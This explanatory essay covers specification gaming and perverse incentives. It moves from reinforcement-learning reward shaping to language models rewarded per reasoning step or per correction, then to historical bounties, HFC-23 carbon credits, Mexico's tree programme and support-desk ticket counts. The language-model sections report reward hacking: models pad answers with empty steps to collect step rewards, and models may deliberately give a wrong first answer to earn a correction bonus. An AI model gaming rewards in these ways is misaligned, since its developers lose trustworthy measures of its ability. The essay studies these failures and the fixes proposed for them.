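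When a poorly chosen potential function Φ is used only for shaping, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may take much longer to find it. Wiewiora warns that if the agent's starting value estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If Φ instead defines the task, the agent will pursue whatever Φ measures.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward was the change in the number of squares that a sensor did not read as dirty. Since the sensor couldn't detect dirt under rugs, covering dirt counted as much as picking it up. The trained robot reached a reading of 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin.

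Osei had also added potential-based bonuses to help the robot find its way. These bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so they couldn't prevent the cheating, because the best policy for the sensor reward didn't require the bin. With examples of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or ending the episode with dirt still on board, the robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces. It trained on a single layout, so we can infer little about other floors. The failure also differs from recycling, because the robot never put any dirt back. Its progress was false to begin with, so penalizing retreat wouldn't help.

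An agent may also be able to change Φ directly. In another of Metoyer's experiments, the agents had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. On the key-and-door task, only 2 of 80 training runs with this action succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset action usually failed even though resetting could not earn more than 0.75 points and, in the layouts Metoyer checked, they could always earn more by reaching the goal. The best behaviour Metoyer found was to reset the needs once or twice on the way to the goal. When each reset deducted 0.1 points, the agents succeeded in every run.

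Finally, neither formula penalizes damage to anything that Φ leaves out. If the CoastRunners boat had been rewarded for the change in its distance along the course, circling in the lagoon would no longer have earned any reward, but ramming another boat to get ten metres ahead still would have.

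## Language models rewarded for each step or each correction

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve maths and programming problems. In the simplest setup, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward only if it is right. On hard problems a model may almost never earn this reward, much like an agent that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* at random, so some developers have added rewards for each sound step of reasoning or for each corrected mistake. A model can collect more of these rewards by writing sound steps that don't help solve the problem, or by making mistakes and then correcting them.

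### Pay per step

A *process reward model* scores each step of another model's solution, usually between 0 and 1, for whether the reasoning is still correct at that point. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, built one without human graders. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. They then trained the process reward model to predict these labels.

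Such a label records whether the problem is still solvable, not whether the step brought the solution closer. If a solution is on the right track after its second step, adding the line "Step 2 is now complete" leaves it on the right track. That line should therefore get the same label as the second step, even though it contributes nothing.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the sum of its step scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to write more and more steps. In one sample, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The first five steps only name the stages of a solution ("Establish formula", "Solve"), yet they score between 0.93 and 0.98. By the end, each step is a single word or an emoji and scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The sample earned a return of 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, it must have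 had well over a hundred steps.

The last steps scored low but still above zero. A correct answer earned 5 points in the main training runs, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each were worth slightly more than solving the problem.

Russell and Norvig's remedy for the vacuum cleaner also gives a reward at every step, based on how many squares are clean at that point. It works because the owner decides how long the vacuum cleaner runs. A language model controls when it stops writing, so if every step earns a reward, it can keep increasing its total by adding steps. Unlike the recycling robot, it doesn't need to undo any work to do this, because an empty step adds to the total without changing the solution.

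The obvious fixes are to penalize length or to divide the total reward by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both by padding a correct solution. With the length penalty, adding nonsense lines at the end or repeating a middle step still raised the return well above the original's. When they repeated the last sentence often enough, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both fixes.

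### Three ways to stop paying for padding

Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs, called Clip and Delta. Under Clip, a step with score p earns

min(p − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses points. Padding can therefore never raise the total, and bad padding lowers it.

Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last step earns no step reward, because the check on the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. In a solution of five steps with scores p₁ to p₅, the rewards are

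p₁ − p₂, p₂ − p₃, p₃ − p₄, p₄ and 0.

Every term in the sum cancels except p₁, however many steps the model inserts. The same happens if the sum starts at a later step, so the rewards from the third step onwards add up to p₃.

This resembles potential-based shaping with the subtraction reversed. In shaping, the terms cancel to leave a constant that the agent can't affect. With Delta, they leave the score of the step the model has just written, and that score determines whether training makes the step more likely. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so a long run of padding no longer increases the credit for the steps before it.

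In theory, Delta still leaves one loophole. An empty step that scores 0.97 gets 0.97 points of credit, while a final step gets none beyond the reward for a correct answer. Applying Clip first closes the loophole, because then no step can get positive credit from its score.

Gao and colleagues compared the rewards on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The accuracies below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

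| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16% was measured after the first of five training rounds, because performance got much worse later. Rewarding each step made the model less than half as accurate as it was before training. The repairs undid the damage but added little. The best of them beat the plain reward for correct answers by 0.86 points, and on a test of 5,000 problems the sampling error in each accuracy is about 0.65 points. With greedy decoding, the combined repair beat the plain reward on five of six models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly by less than a point. These are small models from 2024, so the size of the gain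 is weak evidence about current ones, but the arithmetic of the padding doesn't depend on model size.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with their minimum. People who use a process reward model to choose between finished solutions often judge each one by its worst step, since one false step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues argued that training should do the same, so in their method every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

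The paper's example is a solution with three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum of the step rewards made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely. Together, these changes can lead a model to plan and then stop, a failure the paper calls "only thinking, not solving". Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

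To compare the rules, suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model inserts ten empty steps before the last one. Clip uses a threshold of 0.8.

| Total step reward | No padding | Ten empty steps scoring 0.9 | Ten empty steps scoring 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.35 | 12.35 | 4.55 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

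A model can raise the sum of its step rewards by padding its answer, but it can't raise the minimum that way. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on the sum collapsed at the beginning, while training on the minimum performed about as well as rewarding correct answers and took 30% as many training steps. Their best model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the minimum plus a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

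With both Clip and the minimum, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, so the safest solution may be a very short one. Cheng and colleagues saw models shrink their solutions to a single step or to none, and they changed the baseline in their training method to prevent single-step solutions. Padding also returned, because some long, highly repetitive solutions happened to end in the right answer and the answer checker accepted them. Training on these solutions caused a sudden collapse within five updates.

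### Milestones, length penalties and gates

Another option is to fix in advance the list of steps that earn reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. An AI judge gave partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, in 10.2% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and in 92.2% after training with the milestones. If each milestone earns credit only once, a model gains nothing by writing more steps than it needs.

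Partial credit can still reward a model that never finishes. Clay and colleagues first trained one version of the model to avoid the right answer. After they introduced the milestones, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The method also requires someone who knows the solution well enough to list its parts, which is easy for one problem but laborious for a hundred thousand.

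In a second task, a model had to produce a particular film quotation. The reward depended only on whether the quotation appeared somewhere in the output, so a model could have earned it by writing until the words turned up. Clay and colleagues therefore added a length penalty against "rambling".

Developers of AI agents that search the web or use other tools often give them small bonuses for good habits, such as looking things up. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma recommends a correctness gate, which makes the bonuses depend on whether the answer is right.

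A gate, which gives the bonus only when the final answer is right, solves only part of the problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each search adds 0.1. A model that searches fifty times and answers wrongly gets 5 points without a gate and none with one. But a model that searches fifty times and answers correctly still gets 6 points, against 1.1 for a model that needed only one search. The bonus is still a gross measure on every problem the model can solve, so it also needs a cap.

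### Fixed answers and spoiled answers

A model that checks its own work can turn right answers into wrong ones, so counting only its corrections raises the same question as counting a robot's cleanings. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models two attempts at each problem. Before the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error, whether or not there was one. They measured the percentage of all problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer and the percentage on which it spoiled a right one.

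| Test and method | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 4.6 | 15.8 | −11.2 |
| MATH, STaR | 5.4 | 19.6 | −14.2 |
| MATH, STaR with right-to-right examples | 2.6 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 5.8 | 1.4 | +4.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 7.9 | 4.9 | +3.0 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 9.8 | 11.0 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 15.2 | 3.0 | +12.2 |

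The original model on MATH was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it revised its answers, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, although it fixed nearly one answer in twenty. Self-Refine, which prompts the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer, was tested on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It fixed more programs than the original model did, but it broke even more than it fixed. Counting only the fixes would therefore favour Self-Refine, even though it was the worse method overall.

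The STaR rows come close to an experiment on gross measures. In STaR, a model trains on selected samples of its own work. Kumar and colleagues first kept only samples in which a wrong answer became a right one, so the selection rewarded corrections and ignored right answers that became wrong. After this training, the model corrected slightly more wrong answers but also changed many more right answers to wrong ones. When they added samples in which both answers were right, the model almost stopped spoiling right answers, but it also made only about half as many corrections.

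### A bonus that favours a wrong first answer

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on both attempts. Ordinary rewards for correct answers had not been enough, because the models learned to give their best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this can score as well as learning to find their own mistakes.

To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The rewards for the two attempts then add up to

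r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α sets the size of the bonus. Two right answers earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Whenever α is above 1, a model that already knows the answer would get a higher total by getting it wrong first.

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so correcting a wrong first answer earned 11 points, while two correct answers earned 2. A model that could reliably answer correctly twice would still score higher on average by making its first answer wrong, if it then recovered the right answer more than 18% of the time.

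The bonus is a net measure, since a spoiled answer loses as much as a fixed one gains. It fails because the model produces the baseline, so it can earn a larger bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. A baseline that the model can't change would prevent this. SCoRe could measure progress from a blank page by also giving the first answer a bonus of αr₁. The total would then be r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, and a wrong first answer would never help.

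SCoRe had two safeguards against the exploit. One was a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. In the first half of training, only the second answers earned a reward, and a strong KL penalty kept the first answers close to the original ones. The bonus was added in the second half, when the penalty's weight on MATH was 0.01 instead of 0.1. By then the penalty was probably too weak to outweigh a gain of 9 points.

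The other brake was more important. Kumar and colleagues note in an appendix that they used a discount factor of 0, so no reward for the second answer counted towards the first. With a discount factor γ, the first answer's return would have been

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

If a model can get the second answer right either way, a wrong first answer earns a higher return only if γα is above 1. With γ = 0, the return is just r₁, so training favours a right first answer whatever the bonus is. By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so the bonus only makes the difference in reward between right and wrong eleven times as large.

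Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model went back to repeating its first answer. This run couldn't reveal the exploit, because γα was only 0.8. With α = 10 and the same γ, spoiling the first answer would have raised the model's return from 1.8 to 8.8.

On MATH, SCoRe raised the accuracy of first answers from 52.6% to 60.0%, and a run without the bonus also reached 60.0%. The bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%. On HumanEval, the accuracy of first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

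### A model that argues with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have since reported this exploit in practice. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, they trained models to decide when to give up a disputed answer. They warn that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer encourages a model to make its first answer worse, and write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They do not say how often it happened or which version of the reward produced it, so their report is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is.

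In their method, called Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question and then, in a separate context, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer. It next rules on whether the answer proposed in that objection is correct, and finally commits to an answer. Apart from deductions for unreadable output, the reward is

R = c₁ + βc₂ + 0.4v − 0.5g − 0.5s.

Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 if the first and final answers are right, and v is 1 if the ruling is right. The model loses half a point (g = 1) if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. It also loses half a point (s = 1) if its first answer was wrong and its final answer is still wrong after a right objection. The factor β is normally 1, but 2 when both the first answer and the objection are wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer by itself.

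When the ruling is correct, a model that is right from start to finish earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 points. If it starts wrong and accepts a correct objection, it earns 1.4. If it starts wrong, rejects a wrong objection and then finds the right answer, it earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. A model that deliberately gives a wrong first answer can therefore earn as much as one that is right throughout, but no more.

Abbasloo and Cheng also tested a less safe reward. It gave only 0.5 points for a right first answer and added 0.3 when the model corrected a mistake by itself. An honest run then earned 1.9 points, and a run with such a correction earned 2.7. Even so, on 327 questions, the one model they trained this way got only one fewer first answer right than a model trained with the main reward. An incentive to spoil first answers doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so, at least within the 150 steps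 of this comparison.

Abbasloo and Cheng checked for the exploit by comparing first-answer accuracy at the same points in training. On nine benchmarks, it rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. A rise alone is weak evidence against the exploit, as they acknowledge, because every kind of training they tried produced one. A model could also spoil a few answers while improving many others. They also trained models only to answer correctly, which gives no reward for spoiling a first answer, and these are a more informative comparison. Those models reached 54.1% and 37.0%, so Self-Disagreement does not clearly lower first-answer accuracy.

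A model could also collect rewards for corrections by adopting whatever answer the objection proposes. The final answer matched the objection's answer 69% of the time in models rewarded only for the first answer, and 39% to 42% of the time in models also rewarded for a correct ruling. Unreadable answers, a third possible loophole, stayed below 2% in the Self-Disagreement runs. All of these checks would miss a model that refuses every objection, so the reward has a separate penalty for that.

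Abbasloo and Cheng also ran SCoRe on both models with α = 10. First answers again improved on those of the original models, reaching 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. The Gemma figure is about four points below those of the other trained models, but it varied so much between runs that it is hard to attribute the gap to the bonus.

In their main test, they challenged each model's answers with objections from 17 sources, most of them other language models. Multiplying the rates they report for Qwen3-8B gives the following percentages of all cases.

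| Training | Fixed | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 19.0 | −4.7 |
| Correct answers only | 12.6 | 20.5 | −7.9 |
| SCoRe | 13.0 | 20.8 | −7.8 |
| Self-Disagreement | 7.5 | 4.7 | +2.8 |

Self-Disagreement fixes the fewest answers of the four, about half as many as the untrained model. It is the only one with a positive net effect, because it gives up far fewer right answers. However, it also rejects many correct objections. It ended on the right answer in 53% of the cases where only the objection was right, compared with 84% for the untrained model. A developer can shift this balance by changing the penalties. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing a correct objection from 0.5 to 2, the model accepted more correct objections but also more incorrect ones.

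They also argue that a reward for the final answer alone can't distinguish a model that keeps a right answer from one that discards it and finds it again, and that training for accuracy increasingly leads to the second pattern. Their figures support part of this, since they count right answers surrendered under challenge but not answers recovered afterwards. Over 290 steps of training on correct answers only, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of right answers the model surrendered rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. Individual checkpoints fluctuate, but the trend across 30 of them was upward, by about 1.3 points per hundred steps.

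The rise in answers the model gave up is also unlikely to be a case of the model creating work for itself. In this training, the model answered once, with no objection and no second attempt, so it was never rewarded for a correction.

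## Bounties and credits paid per unit removed

Governments have long paid people by the unit to get rid of things, from rats to greenhouse gases. The payer counts the units removed but rarely knows how many are left, so a bounty pays on a gross measure. The most famous example, a bounty on cobras in Delhi, probably never went wrong in the way people say. There is better evidence that a bounty on rats in Hanoi went wrong, and stronger evidence still for a little-known carbon credit.

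### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that plague would reach the city from southern China. Researchers had recently found that rat fleas spread the disease, and brown rats had colonised the new sewers under the French quarter. The city offered a bounty of about one cent per rat and accepted a tail as proof, because officials didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall.

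The historian Michael Vann came across the episode in the 1990s, in a file in the French colonial archives called "Destruction of Animals in the City". In Franceschini's interview *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann describes about a hundred identical forms with daily totals of rats killed between April and July. The totals started in the hundreds. On the radio show Freakonomics, Vann gives totals of 7,442 for 19 May and 20,114 for 12 June. The totals then fell, and the last form recorded no rats.

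A tail was poor proof that a rat had been killed. Some people cut off the tail and released the rat so that it could breed. Others farmed rats in villages outside the city, and smugglers brought them in from across Tonkin (northern Vietnam), much as Russell and Norvig's robot might bring in dirt from outside. New rats were cheap, since one pair can produce 35 to 70 young a year, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*.

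The authorities took about three months to discover the rat farms. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials noticed rats without tails just outside Hanoi and found the farms when they investigated. On Freakonomics, Vann says a health official discovered a farm while looking round a village. The French turned to quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing corpses. They considered these measures more effective, but residents were angry about them.

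The file contained only numbers. Vann pieced the rest together from memoirs, medical records and other archives in France and Hanoi. This evidence is good reason to believe that the farms existed, but not enough to work out how many of the tails came from them. We can't work that out from the daily totals either, because accounts differ on who killed the rats. Freakonomics and Saigoneer attribute the June peak to hired hunters in the sewers, and say the city offered the bounty to everyone only later. Franceschini dates the bounty to April. If the hunters did the killing, the rise up to June has nothing to do with farming. Vann also told Saigoneer that the scheme increased the number of rats in Hanoi, but the figures in the file cover only dead rats.

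In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began paying $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who was already trapping and tracking the pigs there, estimated that the post had about 1,000. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than 1,000, but Holtfreter's data showed the population growing. Some hunters claimed 30 kills in places where Holtfreter thought nobody could have found that many pigs.

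A meat processor told Freakonomics that a few people had called to ask for spare tails, and a taxidermist said that a piglet cost $5 or $10, so someone could have bought one and made at least $30 on its tail without hunting. But the post's conservation office had no record of cheating, and most people there thought it was rare. The pig population also had other reasons to grow, since a drought was ending and the post gave hunters leftover canteen food as bait, which fattened the pigs they missed. The growth is therefore good evidence that the bounty failed but weak evidence of fraud. The bounty ended after three years, at a cost of about $125,000, enough for some 3,100 tails.

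### The cobras of Delhi

In the Delhi story, British officials offer money for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. When the officials cancel the scheme, the breeders release their snakes, and the city has more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. In *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019), the economist Bibek Debroy finds little historical evidence for it.

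The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched old newspapers and government records and published the results in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. Most of what it found concerns Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras.

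That September, a London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people had bred cobras for the money. It added that Madras had so much wild land that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. If that is right, the count rose more than 5,000-fold in a year without any breeding, so a steep rise in a bounty count is poor evidence of farming.

Officials in Bombay took the rumour seriously. They wrote in 1877 that a higher reward for snakes would "put a premium on breeding them", but cited no case of it. Ten years later they asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding, and its secretary, H. M. Phipson, called it "highly improbable". He knew of no cobras that had bred in confinement. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government of India, said in 1891 that breeding could never pay because snakes take so long to grow.

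Phipson's letter weakens Fayrer's argument. Phipson wrote that people often collected wild snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. If hatchlings earned the reward, a breeder didn't have to raise adults. The egg collectors themselves weren't creating the snakes they turned in, since the eggs would probably have hatched anyway. Phipson also made a better argument than Fayrer's, that nobody was known to have bred cobras in captivity.

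The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a cobra farm or a prosecution. The group campaigns on behalf of snakes, and its search may have missed records. But officials who cited the fear of breeding to argue against higher rewards had good reason to record a real case.

### Waste gas worth more than the product

Much more money was at stake in the carbon market. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), industrialised countries could use credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another gas that traps as much heat.

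Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as a waste gas. Weight for weight, HFC-23 warms the climate 11,700 times as much as carbon dioxide does, so destroying one tonne could earn 11,700 credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 19 such projects, out of more than 2,000 in the CDM, had produced 51% of all its credits up to then (EIA 2010). Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts their total at over 540 million credits, which corresponds to about 46,000 tonnes of HFC-23.

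The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid for the destruction of greenhouse gas, although what mattered was the amount in the atmosphere. A factory that makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and burns it leaves the atmosphere roughly unchanged, but the buyer of the resulting credits can then emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This cycle therefore adds to pollution, whereas the recycling robot left its floor no dirtier than a robot that didn't recycle dirt would have.

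River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, another campaign group's account, gives the prices. Buyers paid around $140,000 for the destruction of a tonne of HFC-23, or about $12 per credit. This was 70 times the cost of burning the gas, which must therefore have been about $2,000. In the profit condition, the reward w is $140,000 and the cost r of burning the gas is $2,000. With d for the cost of making the gas and qF for the expected penalty, making a tonne in order to burn it pays whenever

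d + qF < $138,000.

A factory can get its extra tonne of waste either by making more refrigerant or by running the plant so that each tonne of refrigerant produces more waste. EIA notes that the amount of waste varies widely with how a factory equips and operates its plant. The rates below are illustrative.

| HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant | Refrigerant made per tonne of HFC-23 | Credit income per tonne of refrigerant, after burning the gas |
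|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 100 tonnes | $1,380 |
| 2 tonnes | 50 tonnes | $2,760 |
| 3 tonnes | 33 tonnes | $4,140 |

At the highest rate, a factory could give its refrigerant away and still make money, as long as the refrigerant cost less than $4,140 a tonne to produce. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that for some waste gases, income from credits can exceed the cost of producing the main product. By running its plant less efficiently, a factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could also move from the lowest rate in the table to the highest and gain $27.6 million a year, minus any added production costs.

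The CDM's safeguards were mainly meant to establish a realistic baseline for each project. In 2007, Wara questioned whether the HFC-23 projects were achieving cuts that wouldn't have happened anyway. The best evidence came from *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), which examined data from the registered projects. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. This comparison is close to the fair test for self-created work, which is to see what happens when redoing the work pays nothing. Calel (2011), commenting on the article, called the evidence compelling.

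By then the regulators had already acted. The campaign group CDM Watch (now Carbon Market Watch) had asked them to revise the crediting rules, using the same kind of monitoring data to argue that factories were deliberately maximising their credits. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a United Nations panel confirmed major loopholes and the CDM's Executive Board suspended the rules in 2010. The panel then drafted a new version, which went to the board in May 2011.

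A later study by RFF, an American research institute, was more favorable to the projects. Carbon Pulse reports that the study found some factories had increased refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the period that set their baselines, and so received too many credits. Other projects received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. That conclusion is about all the projects combined, so it is compatible with Schneider's finding that factories made more waste gas when doing so was profitable.

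Something similar happened in Russia under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied factories that destroyed HFC-23 and another very potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects dropped safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. One of the sites was the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

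Physics Today notes that at two or more of the Russian plants, waste gas rose with no corresponding rise in the main product. That makes the extra waste much harder to explain innocently, for example by growing demand for the product. Schneider was a member of the CDM's Executive Board when the Russian study appeared, so the criticism would be hard to dismiss as coming from an opponent of carbon credits.

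Madras could halve its reward for a cobra, but a carbon market can't cut the price of credits from burning HFC-23 if those credits are to count the same as any other. Burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. Paying for the equipment directly would have been far cheaper. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a 2006 *New York Times* report on a factory in Quzhou, China, where a $5 million incinerator would bring in credits worth about $500 million. A grant for the incinerator would also have given the factory no reason to make more gas.

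### Clearing forest to plant trees

Some farmers in Mexico appear to have cleared trees before enrolling in a programme that paid them to plant trees. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador introduced the programme, Sembrando Vida ("Sowing Life"), after taking office in 2018. By early 2021 it was paying about 420,000 farmers 4,500 pesos (roughly $213) a month to plant fruit and timber trees, according to Bloomberg's *How Mexico’s Vast Tree-Planting Program Ended Up Encouraging Deforestation*. Farmers needed at least 2.5 hectares available for planting to join.

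The programme paid per farmer rather than per tree, but land covered in jungle did not qualify. Clearing the land took some labour, and the farmer could use or sell the wood. One participant, Antonio, told Bloomberg that the programme's representatives were only looking for cleared land. Antonio's family already had some, but their cows grazed on it, so they cut down forest instead. In Chiapas, Joselino Álvarez wanted to keep some young trees to shade coffee and cacao. Mexico News Daily's *Is the massive government tree-planting program doing more harm than good?* reports that staff refused and told Álvarez the plot had "to start from zero".

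If the baseline is the state of the plot on the day the farmer joins, every sapling counts as a gain, even if the plot was forest a month earlier. The programme had about 660 million plants in the ground or in nurseries by the end of 2020, with no deduction for the trees that farmers felled to make room.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental organisation that had worked with the government to monitor the programme, used satellite images to estimate the losses missing from the account. It estimated that the programme may have caused the loss of nearly 73,000 hectares of forest cover in 2019, almost half of what the same region loses in an average year to illegal logging and changes in land use. Avispa Midia's *Deforestation and Corruption, results of Sembrando Vida in Southern Mexico* puts the damaged area at 11.2% of the land in the programme.

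The newspaper *El Universal* obtained the locations of 5,142 plots in the state of Quintana Roo and found clearing on at least 1,032 of them, about one in five, according to Mexico News Daily's *Over 2,500 hectares cleared in Quintana Roo in order to plant trees*. Satellite images can't show why a farmer cut down trees, or whether the farmer would have done it anyway. The interviews are better evidence of motive, but they cover only a few people.

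The government has disputed the charge. In EcoAméricas' *Impacts of Mexican agroforestry drive scrutinized*, undersecretary Hugo Paulín replied that the programme doesn't accept deforested or burnt land. A local representative told Bloomberg that farmers in Antonio's village had planted on old pasture. The ministry in charge didn't answer detailed questions. Mexico Solidarity Project's *Sembrando Vida*, written by supporters, calls the 73,000-hectare figure an unsupported accusation.

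A later study supports WRI on the direction of the effect. Perez Ponciano and Rojas (2025), in *Sembrando Vida*, used satellite images, programme records and quasi-experimental methods, which estimate what would have happened without the programme. They found that in Chiapas the programme reduced forest cover by an average of 1,166 to 1,524 hectares per municipality. The result held across several ways of measuring how widely the programme had spread. These methods account better than a simple before-and-after comparison for land that farmers might have cleared anyway, but they don't measure how much of the loss came from people clearing land to qualify.

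José Iván Zúñiga, a manager at WRI Mexico, told Bloomberg that with good maintenance until 2030 the new trees could capture two to three times the carbon lost at the start. To make that happen, he wanted the government to register the plots legally and keep them as forest for at least 30 years. Juan Manuel Herrera, a forestry engineer in Campeche, expected only 10% to 30% of the trees in some regions to survive. Even if the new trees recapture the carbon, a plantation of fruit and timber trees doesn't replace the wildlife of a jungle.

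### Paying for trees that are still there

In Hanoi, in the HFC-23 factories and in Mexico, the people being paid could cheaply produce whatever the payer wanted to remove or repair. Cobra breeders probably couldn't, which is another reason to doubt the Delhi story. We can't infer from these cases how often bounties fail, because people retell the ones that backfired and have little reason to write about the ones that worked.

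None of the animal bounties above has good evidence of reducing the population it targeted. The evidence is better for Mexico's payments to landowners for keeping their forest. An evaluation summarised by PROFOR, a forestry programme at the World Bank, found that the payments reduced the loss of tree cover by about 40% in areas at high risk of deforestation. This estimate is imprecise because the data were limited and forest cover changed little during the study, but earlier studies found reductions of 20% to 50%.

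Under this kind of payment, a landowner gains nothing by felling trees and replanting them. Its weakness, as the World Bank's *Paying for ecosystem services, a successful approach to reducing deforestation in Mexico* points out, is that owners who never meant to cut their trees are especially eager to join, so the government pays for forest that was already safe. López Obrador's government sharply cut the budget for paying people to look after the jungle when it introduced Sembrando Vida. In Yucatán, Bloomberg visited a burnt clearing planted with saplings, whose owner had previously been paid to care for the jungle there.

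## Tickets, bugs, lines of code and tokens as targets at work

Few employers pay a bounty per item, but many count what their staff do, and bonuses, rankings or job security can depend on the count. Support desks count tickets, each of which records one customer's problem and is closed by an employee when the problem is supposed to be over. Software counts the closures automatically, but finding out whether a fix still works a week later means asking the customer.

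### Closing a ticket without solving the problem

Suppose two people each answer calls for eight hours. The careful one spends 12 minutes on each call and solves 90% of the problems, while the quick one spends 4 minutes and solves 25%. Anyone whose problem isn't solved calls again, and a repeat call is as likely to succeed as a first call.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 40 | 120 |
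| Problems solved | 36 | 30 |
| Customers who call again | 4 | 90 |
| Calls per solved problem | 1.1 | 4 |
| Minutes per solved problem | 13.3 | 16 |

The quick worker closes three times as many tickets but solves fewer problems. The 90 repeat calls then go back into the queue for the whole desk to close the next day.

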